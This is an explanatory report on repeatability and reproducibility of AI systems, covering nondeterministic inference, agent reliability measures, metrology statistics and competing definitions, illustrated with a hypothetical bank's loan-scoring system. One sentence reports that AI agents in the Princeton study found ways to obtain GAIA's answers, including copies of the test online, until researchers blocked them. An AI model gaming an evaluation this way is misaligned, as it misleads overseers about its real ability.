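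To apply another temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 100 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 0.81 and 0.01. The probability of the wrong income falls to 0.01 ÷ 0.82, or 1.2 per cent. It approaches zero as the temperature does.

Fixing the seed also makes the word choices repeatable at any temperature, provided the probabilities stay exactly the same. At temperature zero, the seed does not affect the choice of words because the software makes no random pick. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes temperature zero plus a fixed seed as the usual way to get the same output twice, and points to experiments in which it failed.

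### Why temperature zero is not enough

The variation that remains begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,234 becomes 1,230 and 1,238 becomes 1,240. The sum of three numbers then depends on which two the computer adds first:

(1,230 + 4) + 4 = 1,230

1,230 + (4 + 4) = 1,240

In the first line, each 4 is lost to rounding, while in the second the two 4s are added first and their sum is large enough to count. Keeping more digits makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an extreme case in ordinary computer arithmetic. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. He also added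 the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. Language models often use a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps between two and three decimal digits, so the three-digit example is fairly realistic.

A language model does billions of additions for every word, and the hardware doesn't always do them in the same order. Most models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum among many cores and then combine the parts. A GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gets exactly the same answer each time, which suggests that the order in which the cores finish doesn't affect the result. Software engineers have largely designed inference to avoid depending on that order. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the common explanation that results vary because the cores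 finish in an unpredictable order and the parts combine differently each time. Thinking Machines Lab quotes their wording as an example of an incomplete account.

The main cause, in He's account, is that the number of requests a server handles at once varies. Servers group requests from different users into a batch because this is cheaper. The software then chooses a fast way to split up the sums for that batch size, so the batch size determines the order of the additions. If the same requests arrived together again, the server would produce exactly the same outputs. But the bank doesn't control the other users, so the same payslip might be processed in a batch of three at dawn and a batch of forty at noon. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) accepts this explanation and adds that two outputs can differ even if the GPU generates no random numbers.

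Ten runs on an idle test server may all give the same result because nobody else is using it. This is a good reason to follow PDPC's advice to assess repeatability in the live environment.

The rounding differences are usually harmless, but they matter when two candidate words are nearly tied, because at temperature zero the model picks the more probable word however small the margin. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent on one set-up. On another, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64. Each word the model writes depends on the words before it, so once one word differs, the rest of the two answers can be very different.

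### A thousand answers to one question

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave the large open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

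He then replaced the parts of the software that add up long lists of numbers with versions that always add them in the same order, whatever the batch size. With this batch-invariant software, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for his explanation, because the GPU still used many cores and still rounded numbers.

The fix slows the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after some improvement. The improved version therefore took about 62 per cent longer than the ordinary software. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. For a bank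 that reads a few thousand payslips a day, either slowdown is probably acceptable.

The larger obstacle is that only the server's operator can install the fix. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can install it immediately, but one that buys access to another company's model over the internet has to ask that company to do it. Even then, the fix guarantees identical results only for one combination of hardware and software. A different type of GPU or a new version of the underlying software may add the numbers in another order and give a different answer, although it will give that answer every time.

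Batch-invariant software addresses rounding differences, but it doesn't stop outputs from changing when the model does. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists silent updates among the sources of variation, because a provider may put a new version behind the same name and change the outputs even if the customer changes nothing. Repeated runs on one afternoon won't detect this. The bank would do better to rerun a fixed set of old applications every week and look for a sudden jump in the number of changed answers. If a provider offers dated versions of its model, the bank should stay with one until it has tested the next.

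### Test scores and retrained models

Small differences between answers can add up to large differences between test scores. Yuan and colleagues ran four open-weight models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They repeated the tests at three levels of numerical precision. The figures below are the standard deviations of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, for the most variable model and a more ordinary one:

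| Model and test | BF16 (16-bit) | FP16 (16-bit, more digits) | FP32 (32-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The 9-point variation comes from a test with only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's score varied by about 1 point. The DeepSeek model reasons at length before it answers, which creates more chances for a near-tie, and the length of its answers varied by thousands of tokens. All four models are small and now old, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current models. Extra digits probably still help, because their benefit follows from how rounding works.

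Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit precision for anyone who reports a single run at temperature zero. Otherwise they prefer several runs at a higher temperature, reported as an average with error bars. They also wrote software that stores a model in 16-bit form to save memory but calculates in 32-bit. Most customers of a commercial model can't choose its precision, so they have to rely on several runs.

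Repeating a training run is even harder. The seed can fix the starting values and the order of the examples. But Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that one calculation, common in training language models but not used at inference, may let the cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. The common explanation for varying outputs is therefore partly right about training. Developers can avoid the problem, but this takes more computation.

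The bank's scoring model is much smaller. With the same data, software and seed on an ordinary processor, the bank should be able to train the same model again. That would show that its records are complete, but not how much the seed affects its recommendations. To measure that effect, the bank should train the model with, say, ten different seeds and count the applicants whose recommendation changes. Two models with equal accuracy can easily disagree about applicants near the 10 per cent threshold.

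### Putting a number on repeatability

A simple measure for systems that either succeed or fail is outcome consistency, which Rabanser and colleagues use in their study of AI agents. The tester runs a task several times and calculates p, the share of runs that succeed. The variance of such results is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when the system succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the measure:

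outcome consistency = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

If the bank's system gets an application right in four runs out of five, p is 0.8 and outcome consistency is 0.6² = 0.36. Two runs of such a system still agree 68 per cent of the time, because both are right in 64 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 4 per cent. The consistency score is lower than the rate of agreement because the scale starts at zero for a system that tosses a coin, whose runs agree half the time.

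The other common measure is the chance that the system succeeds in all of k runs. If the runs are independent, it is pᵏ. A system that gets an application right 90 per cent of the time has a chance of 0.9⁵ = 0.59 of getting it right five times in a row. The two measures treat failure very differently:

| Successes in five runs | p | Outcome consistency | Chance of five successes in five new runs, if p is exact |
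|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 | less than 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A system that always fails is perfectly consistent but has no chance of five successes. The bank needs both figures because outcome consistency measures only repeatability, while pᵏ also depends on accuracy.

Average accuracy alone doesn't show how often a system will get the same application right every time it is run. Suppose two systems are each right 90 per cent of the time. The first has a 90 per cent chance of being right on each run of any application, so it gets about 59 per cent of applications right five times out of five. The second is always right on nine applications in ten and always wrong on the tenth, so it gets 90 per cent right all five times. The tester therefore has to calculate the chance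 of five correct results for each application and then average those chances.

Outcome consistency records only success or failure, so a system that misreads an income in five different ways in five runs scores 1, the maximum. For extracted figures, the bank should compare the figures themselves. The measure also overstates consistency when there are few runs. Over five runs, a system that succeeds or fails at random with equal probability will sometimes get the same result four or five times by chance, and its average score is 0.2 rather than zero.

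Consistency figures quoted from the first version of Rabanser and colleagues' paper are too low. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website that accompanies the study, the original formula gave zero to every task where the runs did not all have the same outcome. Four successes out of five therefore scored the same as an even split. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the researchers corrected it.

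The rarer the change the bank wants to catch, the more runs it needs. AI Verify's check calls for "multiple inferences" without giving a number. Five runs would have a 96 per cent chance of missing an answer that appears eight times in 1,000, as "New York City" did in the Feynman experiment. The bank needs about 300 runs of the same application to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a change that happens in 1 per cent of runs. It could do this only for a sample of cases near the approval threshold, where a small change in the extracted income is most likely to alter the recommendation.

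### The Princeton study of AI agents

The broadest evidence on repeatability comes from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for a fictional airline and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

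Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then made the tasks harder in three ways. They had GPT-4o reword each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. They changed the format of data and tools, for example by writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. They also disrupted 20 per cent of the agents' calls to outside tools, mostly with timeouts and server errors. They calculated twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success) and safety. What they call consistency is close to what PDPC calls repeatability.

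Outcome consistency was modest throughout, and agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 97 per cent chance of solving it at least once in five attempts but only a 3 per cent chance of solving it all five times, so a demonstration of the best attempt can be very misleading. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. The amount of computation they used also varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task.

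Over the two years, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, the average of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were generally more reliable than others, but not by as much as their higher accuracy would suggest.

The robustness results were much better, at least for faults and changed formats, where most models had an accuracy ratio close to 1. The models differed more when instructions were reworded. The newest models still did well on τ-bench, where the rules leave few ways to act on an instruction. But several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead to a different web search and then a different answer.

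The fault test was gentler than it sounds because, in the procedure the paper describes, the testing software retries a disrupted call up to three times, with a growing chance of success, before the agent receives an error. The chance that all three retries fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10 per cent, so only about 2 per cent of calls end in a fault that the agent has to handle. In tests by Iannillo and colleagues, where nearly all the faults were permanent, scores fell by more than half. The Princeton results are therefore weak evidence of how agents cope with a long outage.

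Even so, the study gives good evidence that repeatability and robustness come apart. Princeton University's tracker ranks the 15 agents by overall reliability, and these four show the range:

| Place in the ranking | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 79.0% | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 7th | 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 13th | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 15th | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.92 |

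The agents in seventh and thirteenth place are about equally accurate. The seventh has almost perfect robustness but the lowest outcome consistency of all 15 agents, while the thirteenth is more consistent and less robust. If a bank tested only one of these properties, its choice between the two agents would depend on which one it tested.

An agent can be this inconsistent and still score 0.99 for robustness because the robustness ratio compares averages. If an agent solves a different half of the tasks on every run, it will also solve about half of them when someone rewords the instructions, so the ratio stays near 1. The score is correct as an average, but a customer's refund can still depend on the run. By contrast, the last agent in the table is consistent largely because it fails the same tasks every time.

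Some of the measured inconsistency probably doesn't come from the models. On GAIA the agents use the live web, where pages can change between runs. On τ-bench a simulated customer may phrase a request differently from one run to the next. In both cases the scenario is not quite the same, although PDPC's definition requires it to be. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so their results also include variation from random sampling. But Rabanser and colleagues point out that running the other models at temperature zero may make them look more repeatable than they would be in practice, where a higher temperature sometimes gives better accuracy.

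The study is also limited to two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and to one set of supporting software for each. Its safety scores rely on a language model as the judge. Before the final version, the researchers had to block several ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including copies of the test on the web.

In late November 2026 the tracker still listed the same 15 agents. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all released that April or May. Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Newer models may well do better. In Kelly and colleagues' test of short tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra rarely got a prompt right on one attempt and wrong on another.

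That result bears on an objection that Rabanser and colleagues discuss, that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway and so need no separate test, since a system that is always right is also consistent. They reply that agents are nowhere near that point on realistic tasks, and that two systems with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. Both sides have a case, depending on the task. On short, well-defined questions, the best models are now close enough to perfect accuracy that the bank can learn most of what it needs from their accuracy. There is no such evidence yet for long tasks, where two runs can diverge at any of many steps.

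Rabanser and colleagues also argue that repeatability matters less when a person reviews each output, as the loan officer does. This is true of a coding assistant, whose user can run the code to see whether it works. But the loan officer sees only one recommendation and can't tell whether another run would have produced the opposite. The bank could have the language model read each payslip twice, and alert the officer whenever the readings differ.

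### Repeated errors and useful variation

A system can make the same error every time. Suppose one large employer prints the year's total pay where most payslips show the month's, and the language model always records that figure as the monthly income. The system would pass AI Verify's repeatability check with an outcome consistency of 1, and only a comparison with the true income would reveal the mistake.

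A repeated error is at least easier to find and fix. Once a loan officer notices one inflated income, the bank can rerun the case, trace the figure to the payslip's layout and look for other applicants with the same employer. An error that appears in one run out of twenty is much harder to investigate, because it may not recur when an engineer tries to reproduce it. Until someone notices the repeated error, though, it does more concentrated harm, because it affects every applicant who works for that company, and some of them will receive loans they cannot repay.

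The bank could also make its system look repeatable without improving it, by storing the first answer to each application and returning that answer whenever the same application comes in again. Fixing the seed has a similar effect. If the model gave 5,000 and 8,000 dollars similar probabilities, the stored answer is still whichever came up first, and another applicant with an equally smudged payslip may get the other. It is better to check how close the decision was. If the provider reveals the model's probabilities, the bank can record them and send a close reading, such as 51 per cent to 49, to a loan officer, even if ten runs all agreed.

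*Stochastic CHAOS* goes further and argues that identical outputs should not be the goal at all, because variation is a valuable part of how language models work. This is unconvincing for loan decisions, because two applicants with the same finances have a fair claim to the same answer. The argument is more persuasive for tasks with no single right answer. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time. They add that an agent that can try several routes to a goal may cope better with unexpected obstacles than one that always follows the same plan.

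Even a lender may want some randomness, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The bank could approve a small random share of the applicants just above the 10 per cent threshold and use the results to improve the scoring model. PDPC allows for randomness "introduced by design" and advises organisations to work out how to identify and handle decisions that are not repeatable for this reason. The bank can record the seed and mark each random approval in its log, so that anyone who later reruns the application can get the same result and see that chance played a part.

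## How reproducibility differs from repeatability

Suppose the bank's staff retrain the scoring model several times on the same past loans, and each version gets about 90 per cent of a fixed set of old applications right. This is good repeatability. For the result to be reproducible in PDPC's sense, an independent team would have to get it from the bank's documentation, which would therefore have to include everything the first team knew.

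That condition is hard to meet because the bank's staff know things they have never written down. For example, before the first training run, an analyst might have deleted 4,000 loans from a year when the government let borrowers postpone their repayments, then saved the shorter file without documenting the deletion. If everyone at the bank has trained from that file ever since, their results will agree. But an outside team that follows the documentation and starts from the bank's loan database will include those loans and get a different model.

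Economists have similar trouble with large databases, according to *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by a National Academies committee of US researchers. Two economists can send the same query to the same database and end up with different data, because they clean the records differently or because the database has grown between queries. The bank should therefore keep a dated copy of the original records as well as the cleaned file.

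The bank might also fail to notice that its results depend on its software version. Its computers might run an old statistics package that leaves out any loan with a missing figure, while the current version fills the gap with an average. The same code would then train a different model under each version. In *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, an essay published by the OECD, Odd Erik Gundersen argues that code alone never fully documents a computational experiment, because the result also depends on the software libraries, operating system and hardware. He writes that these can change a result enough to reverse the conclusion. Following PDPC's advice to test whether reproducibility depends on particular conditions would reveal the problem with the old package if someone tries the code on another machine.

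The hardest gap to see is a mistaken belief that the whole team shares. Perhaps everyone at the bank thinks the income column in the old loan records shows pay before tax, when several branches entered pay after tax. Repeating the training won't reveal the mistake. An outsider might ask where the figures came from, but she might also accept the column heading.

### Variation within a team and between teams

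In metrology, the science of measurement, repeatability and reproducibility both refer to how closely results agree, which a laboratory can express as a number. They differ in the conditions of measurement. The field's international vocabulary, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines a *repeatability condition of measurement* as one in which the same operators measure the same or similar objects within a short time, with the same procedure, measuring system, operating conditions and location. For reproducibility, the locations, operators and measuring systems change.

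ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), part of a series of international standards, treats repeatability and reproducibility as two extremes, with the least and the most variation. Its statistical model splits each result into three parts:

result = m + B + e

Here m is the average over all laboratories, B is a shift peculiar to one laboratory, and e is the random error in a single measurement. B stays the same however often a laboratory repeats its own measurement, so those repeats can't reveal it. If B and e vary independently, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

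reproducibility variance = repeatability variance + between-laboratory variance

In the bank's case, each "laboratory" is a team that trains the scoring model from the bank's documentation, and the "measurement" is the model's accuracy on the fixed set of old applications. Suppose the standard deviation of accuracy is 0.5 percentage points between runs by the same team and 1.2 points between teams. The reproducibility variance is then 0.5² + 1.2² = 0.25 + 1.44 = 1.69, and its square root gives an overall standard deviation of 1.3 points.

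These figures also show how far apart two results should be before anyone worries. ISO defines the repeatability limit as the difference that two results from the same laboratory should stay within 95 per cent of the time. The difference between two independent results has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single result. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95 per cent of differences are within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, so the limit is 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8, times the standard deviation of one result. The same factor applies to results from different teams:

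| Comparison | Standard deviation of one result | Largest difference to expect 95 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs by the same team | 0.5 points | 1.4 points |
| One run each by two teams | 1.3 points | 3.6 points |

If the bank reports 90 per cent and a verification team gets 87.4, the 2.6-point difference is unremarkable. The same difference between two of the bank's own runs would suggest that something had changed. If the bank applied its internal limit of 1.4 points to outside teams, it would reject about 45 per cent of results from teams that had followed the documentation faithfully.

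More runs within each team would hardly lower the limit, because 85 per cent of the variance lies between teams. If both the bank and the verification team averaged ten runs, the within-team variance would fall from 0.25 to 0.025, but the limit would only fall from 3.6 to 3.4 points. Better documentation would lower it more, since much of the variation between teams comes from choices the documentation leaves open.

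The between-team figure is hard to estimate. In the second part of the standard, ISO (2025) describes an experiment in which several laboratories each measure the same sample several times. To repeat this design, the bank would need several independent teams, which few banks would pay for. With only two teams, the estimate depends on a single difference between their averages, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the standard deviation of those averages runs from less than half the estimate to about 32 times it. A bank with one verification team will therefore have to choose its tolerance mainly by judgement.

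The bank could more cheaply ask another department to train the model on its own computers. Metrologists call this intermediate precision. *Repeatability/Reproducibility*, a teaching page from the French university AgroParisTech, describes it as keeping the procedure and location the same while the operators and measuring systems may change over a longer period. The other department would probably run into the unrecorded deletion if it started from the database. But it would be less likely to question a belief held across the bank, and the exercise would not satisfy PDPC, which expects reproducibility to involve external parties.

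The ISO calculation covers only results on a continuous scale, such as accuracy or probability of default. For recommendations to approve or refuse a loan, the bank should instead calculate the share of applicants who get the same recommendation from both teams' models.

The calculation measures how closely results agree, not whether they are correct. ISO uses "trueness" for the closeness of the average result to the true value. Suppose the documentation tells every team to count a loan as repaid when the borrower paid it off with a new, larger loan from the same bank. All the teams will then measure accuracy against the same wrong answers. Their results may agree to within a point, and both variances will be small.

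### Who means what

Outside metrology, researchers disagree about what "repeatability" and "reproducibility" mean. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, mention a survey at a parallel computing conference in which only 32 per cent of respondents said they could accurately tell repeatability, reproducibility and replicability apart.

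The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, gives badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines repeatability as meaning that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. Reproducibility means that an independent group can get the same result using the authors' artifacts, which are their programs, data and other digital files. Replicability means that an independent group can get the same result using artifacts it developed itself.

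Until May 2020, ACM used "reproducibility" and "replicability" the other way round. According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), the society swapped them after discussions with the National Information Standards Organization, to match the usage of other sciences. Badges now carry a version number because "Results Replicated" refers to a different test on older papers. ACM's archived page of the old terms is no longer reliable, because it labels reproducibility "different team, different experimental setup" above a definition that involves the authors' own artifacts. The swap also moved ACM's definition of reproducibility further from the one in metrology, the field it took the word from. Reproducibility involves different measuring systems in JCGM's vocabulary, but the same measuring system in ACM's current definition.

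The National Academies report distinguishes reproducibility from replicability by whether the data are the same. Reproducibility means getting consistent results with the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means getting consistent results from separate studies of the same question, each with its own data. The original investigators can replicate their own study if they collect new data.

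Gundersen does not distinguish reproducibility from replication. In *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, he counts an experiment as reproducible if outside researchers can reach the same conclusions using whatever documentation the original team shared. His earlier definition with Kjensmo, which PDPC's wording follows, required the same results. Under the newer definition, outside researchers can reproduce an experiment even if their numbers differ from the original team's.

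"Repeatability" also has a wider meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers experiments that randomly give some people access to an AI system and compare them with people who have none. It uses repeatability as the umbrella term for every check on whether a finding holds when someone repeats part of the research. Reproducibility checks use the same data and the same analysis, robustness checks use the same data with a different analysis, and replicability checks use new data. Robustness here describes a research finding, not how well an AI system handles blurred payslips or overloaded servers.

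| Source | Repeatability | Reproducibility | Replicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDPC | The organisation gets its own result again | An independent team gets the same result from the organisation's documentation | Not defined |
| ISO | Agreement between results from the same operator, equipment and place | Agreement between results from different operators, equipment and places | Not defined |
| ACM before May 2020 | Researchers repeat their own computation | An independent group uses its own artifacts | An independent group uses the authors' artifacts |
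| ACM today | Researchers repeat their own computation | An independent group uses the authors' artifacts | An independent group uses its own artifacts |
| National Academies | Mentioned only as a term in measurement | Same data, code and methods | Same question, new data |
| *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* | The same investigators get the same result | Independent investigators draw the same conclusion from the documentation | Same as reproducibility |
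| *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* | Umbrella term for all such checks | Same data, same analysis | Same question, new data |

Many authors use "repeatability", "reproducibility" and "replicability" even more loosely. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 AI papers whose authors described them as being about one of these. Only 46 were mainly about one of the three as ACM currently defines them. The largest group, about a fifth, dealt with choosing the best of two or more models.

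Apart from the umbrella usage, repeatability is the least disputed term, since most sources take it to mean that the same people do the same thing again. Sources disagree about reproducibility mostly over whether the second team uses the first team's materials. A bank that hires a verification team can avoid this dispute by leaving the word "reproducibility" out of the contract's requirements and listing who will do the work and with which data, code and equipment. JCGM similarly advises metrologists to state, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which did not.

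### What counts as the same result

The contract also has to define "the same result". The strictest standard is identical output, down to the last digit, which the National Academies committee considers reasonable to expect for most computations. The committee accepts a range of values where, for example, processors round differently, but only once the researchers understand the numerical causes. For the loan system, identical output could mean that each of 1,000 old applications gets the same probability of default.

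A looser standard requires only that the new score be within a set tolerance of the original. Two models that are each right about 900 of the 1,000 applications could give different decisions on up to 200 of them, so a matching score supports a claim about the system as a whole but can't settle a dispute about one refusal.

The loosest standard requires only that the verification team reach the same conclusion. The bank may have adopted the new scoring model because it was right about 90 per cent of the old applications, compared with about 88 per cent for the previous model. The verification team's 87.4 per cent is within the tolerance of 3.6 points, but it is below the previous model's score. Under ACM's badge rules, any differences must fall within an acceptable tolerance and also leave a paper's main claims unchanged. The verification team should therefore test the previous model too.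 If that model scores only 85 per cent in the team's test, the team has confirmed the bank's conclusion that the new model is better, even though both scores are lower than the bank's.

Gundersen divides this range differently, into three degrees. An experiment is outcome reproducible if the second team gets the same raw outputs, such as the same classification of every application. It is analysis reproducible if the outputs differ but the same analysis of them leads to the same conclusion. It is interpretation reproducible if the second team reaches that conclusion by a different analysis, for example by adding up the money lost on bad loans instead of counting mistakes. He regards interpretation reproducibility as the most general of the three because the conclusion doesn't depend on one way of calculating it.

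Whether a finding counts as reproduced can depend on whether a new analysis must reach the same conclusion or produce similar numbers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a large project in the social and behavioural sciences, in which researchers reanalysed existing data in other justifiable ways. About 74 per cent of the new analyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34 per cent came close to the original numbers.

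What the bank has to hand over depends on the standard:

| Standard | Example | What the verification team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Identical output | The same probability of default for every test application | The trained models, or the training data, code and seeds; the exact software versions and hardware; the test applications; the bank's own outputs for comparison |
| Score within a tolerance | Accuracy within 3.6 points of the bank's 90 per cent | The training and test data; a full description of the method and its settings; the formula for the score; the tolerance and the reasons for it |
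| Same conclusion | The new model makes fewer mistakes than the old one | A description of the method and of the comparison; an exact statement of the conclusion |

People often forget to share the bank's own outputs. Gundersen notes that nobody can show that two sets of outputs are identical if the original investigators didn't share theirs. The National Academies committee recommends also sharing the intermediate results of any step that involves unavoidable randomness. If the language model might extract a different income from the same payslip on another day, the bank should share the original figures so that the team can check the scoring model separately.

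Written descriptions are the weakest of these materials. In *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, Gundersen calls written language a poor replacement for code and notes that even the order of the steps can affect a result. For example, the instruction "remove duplicate applications and fill in missing incomes" leaves the order unclear. If the bank fills each gap with the average income, that average may differ depending on whether it has already removed the duplicates.

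He therefore classifies attempts by what the second team receives, which may be text alone, text with code, text with data, or all three. Sharing more makes the attempt easier, but success is then weaker evidence for the conclusion. If a team writes its own code, collects its own data, and still reaches the same conclusion, that conclusion doesn't depend on the first team's code or data. Under most definitions in the table of terms, the new data would make this a test of replicability.

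A bank can't email its customers' loan records to outsiders. The National Academies report describes research centres in the United States and Germany that let approved researchers work with confidential data, and a bank could do something similar on its own premises. The drawback is that a team working on the bank's computers also uses the bank's old statistics package, so the team should at least install its own software. It also needs the original records along with the cleaned file, or its analysis will omit the same 4,000 missing loans.

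### Rerunning the code or rebuilding the system

If the bank hands over its code, the quickest check is to run it. Under ACM's current definition, this is enough for reproducibility if an independent group does it. People disagree about whether the check is independent enough to be worth much, because rerunning the code repeats any bugs in it.

Gundersen counts running the same program on the same hardware as repeatability, even when a different person runs it. The only change, he writes, is that "someone else pushes a button", which has little if any value. In his view, using a different computer with different supporting software introduces some real variation, but success still shows only that the result doesn't depend on the original machine.

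Desai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They call a rerun by outsiders "external repeatability", or "dependent reproducibility" if the outsiders also check that the code does what its authors say it does. "Independent reproducibility" requires the second team to write its own code from the published description. They consider this more rigorous because the team has to think through each step and is more likely to notice a flaw.

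A 2017 paper reported that a model could identify suicidal thoughts from brain scans with 91 per cent accuracy. The code and part of the data had been shared, and by reading the code critically, two other researchers found that information from the test cases had influenced which features the model used, a fault known as data leakage. The 91 per cent figure was a large overestimate, and the paper was eventually retracted. A faithful rerun would have produced the same inflated figure, because the leak was part of the procedure.

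Raff and colleagues note that a result may be strictly reproducible but meaningless because of an error in the experimental setup. The National Academies committee agrees that rerunning faulty code gives consistent but incorrect results, but adds that sharing the code gives others a chance to find the fault. In one case, an economist trying to reproduce earlier results exposed errors in a statistics program that many researchers used.

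For the loan system, suppose the code also has a bug that treats a missing debt figure as zero, so that people with no credit record appear to have no debts. The checks differ in which mistakes they are likely to reveal:

| Mistake | Repeat inside the bank | Outside team reruns the code | Outside team rebuilds from the documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded deletion of 4,000 loans | No | Yes, if the team starts from the original records | Yes, if the team starts from the original records |
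| Dependence on an old statistics package | No | Probably, on the team's own computers | Probably |
| Missing debts treated as zero | No | Only if the team reads the code | Probably, if the bug affects the result |
| Refinanced loans counted as repaid, as the documentation instructs | No | Only if someone questions the rule | Only if someone questions the rule |

A rerun on other computers is therefore more useful to a bank than Gundersen's remark about pushing a button might suggest, because it can expose missing files, missing steps and hidden software requirements that would also obstruct an auditor. When ACM introduced its badges, it called the use of the authors' own artifacts "a weak form of reproducibility" but an important first step, which seems about right.

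Rebuilding a model takes much longer than rerunning the original code, and if the results differ, the fault may be in the new code. Two programmers can also make the same mistake independently, particularly if both use the same AI model to write their code. Desai and colleagues argue that a more rigorous check can supersede a less rigorous one, so a result can stand if an independent team has rebuilt it, even when nobody can reproduce it from the original code. This is reasonable for a scientific claim, where the aim is to learn whether a method works in general. It is much less reasonable for a bank that used the original model to refuse applicants. If nobody can rerun that model, the bank can't use a rebuilt one to find out why a particular person was refused, because even an equally accurate copy is a different model.

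Rebuilding only part of the system would avoid much of the expense. Gundersen points out that when the original investigators share everything, an outsider can rewrite a single step and see whether the conclusion still holds. The verification team could rerun the bank's code, then write its own version of the steps that required the most judgement, such as cleaning the records and deciding which past loans count as repaid. If accuracy drops five points when the team uses its own rule for refinanced loans, the team knows which decision to ask the bank about.

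## What independent teams find when they try to reproduce AI results

Most of the evidence on how often outside teams can reproduce AI results comes from published research. Researchers, unlike banks, usually write for outsiders, so a verification team working from the bank's documentation would probably succeed less often.

Some of the clearest figures come from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, a replication study by Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues in the 2025 proceedings of AAAI, a leading AI conference. The team chose the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They excluded eight of the 30 because replicating them would have required new data or special hardware. They spent up to 40 working hours on each of the other 22. They did not contact the original authors, because they thought the documentation should contain everything necessary.

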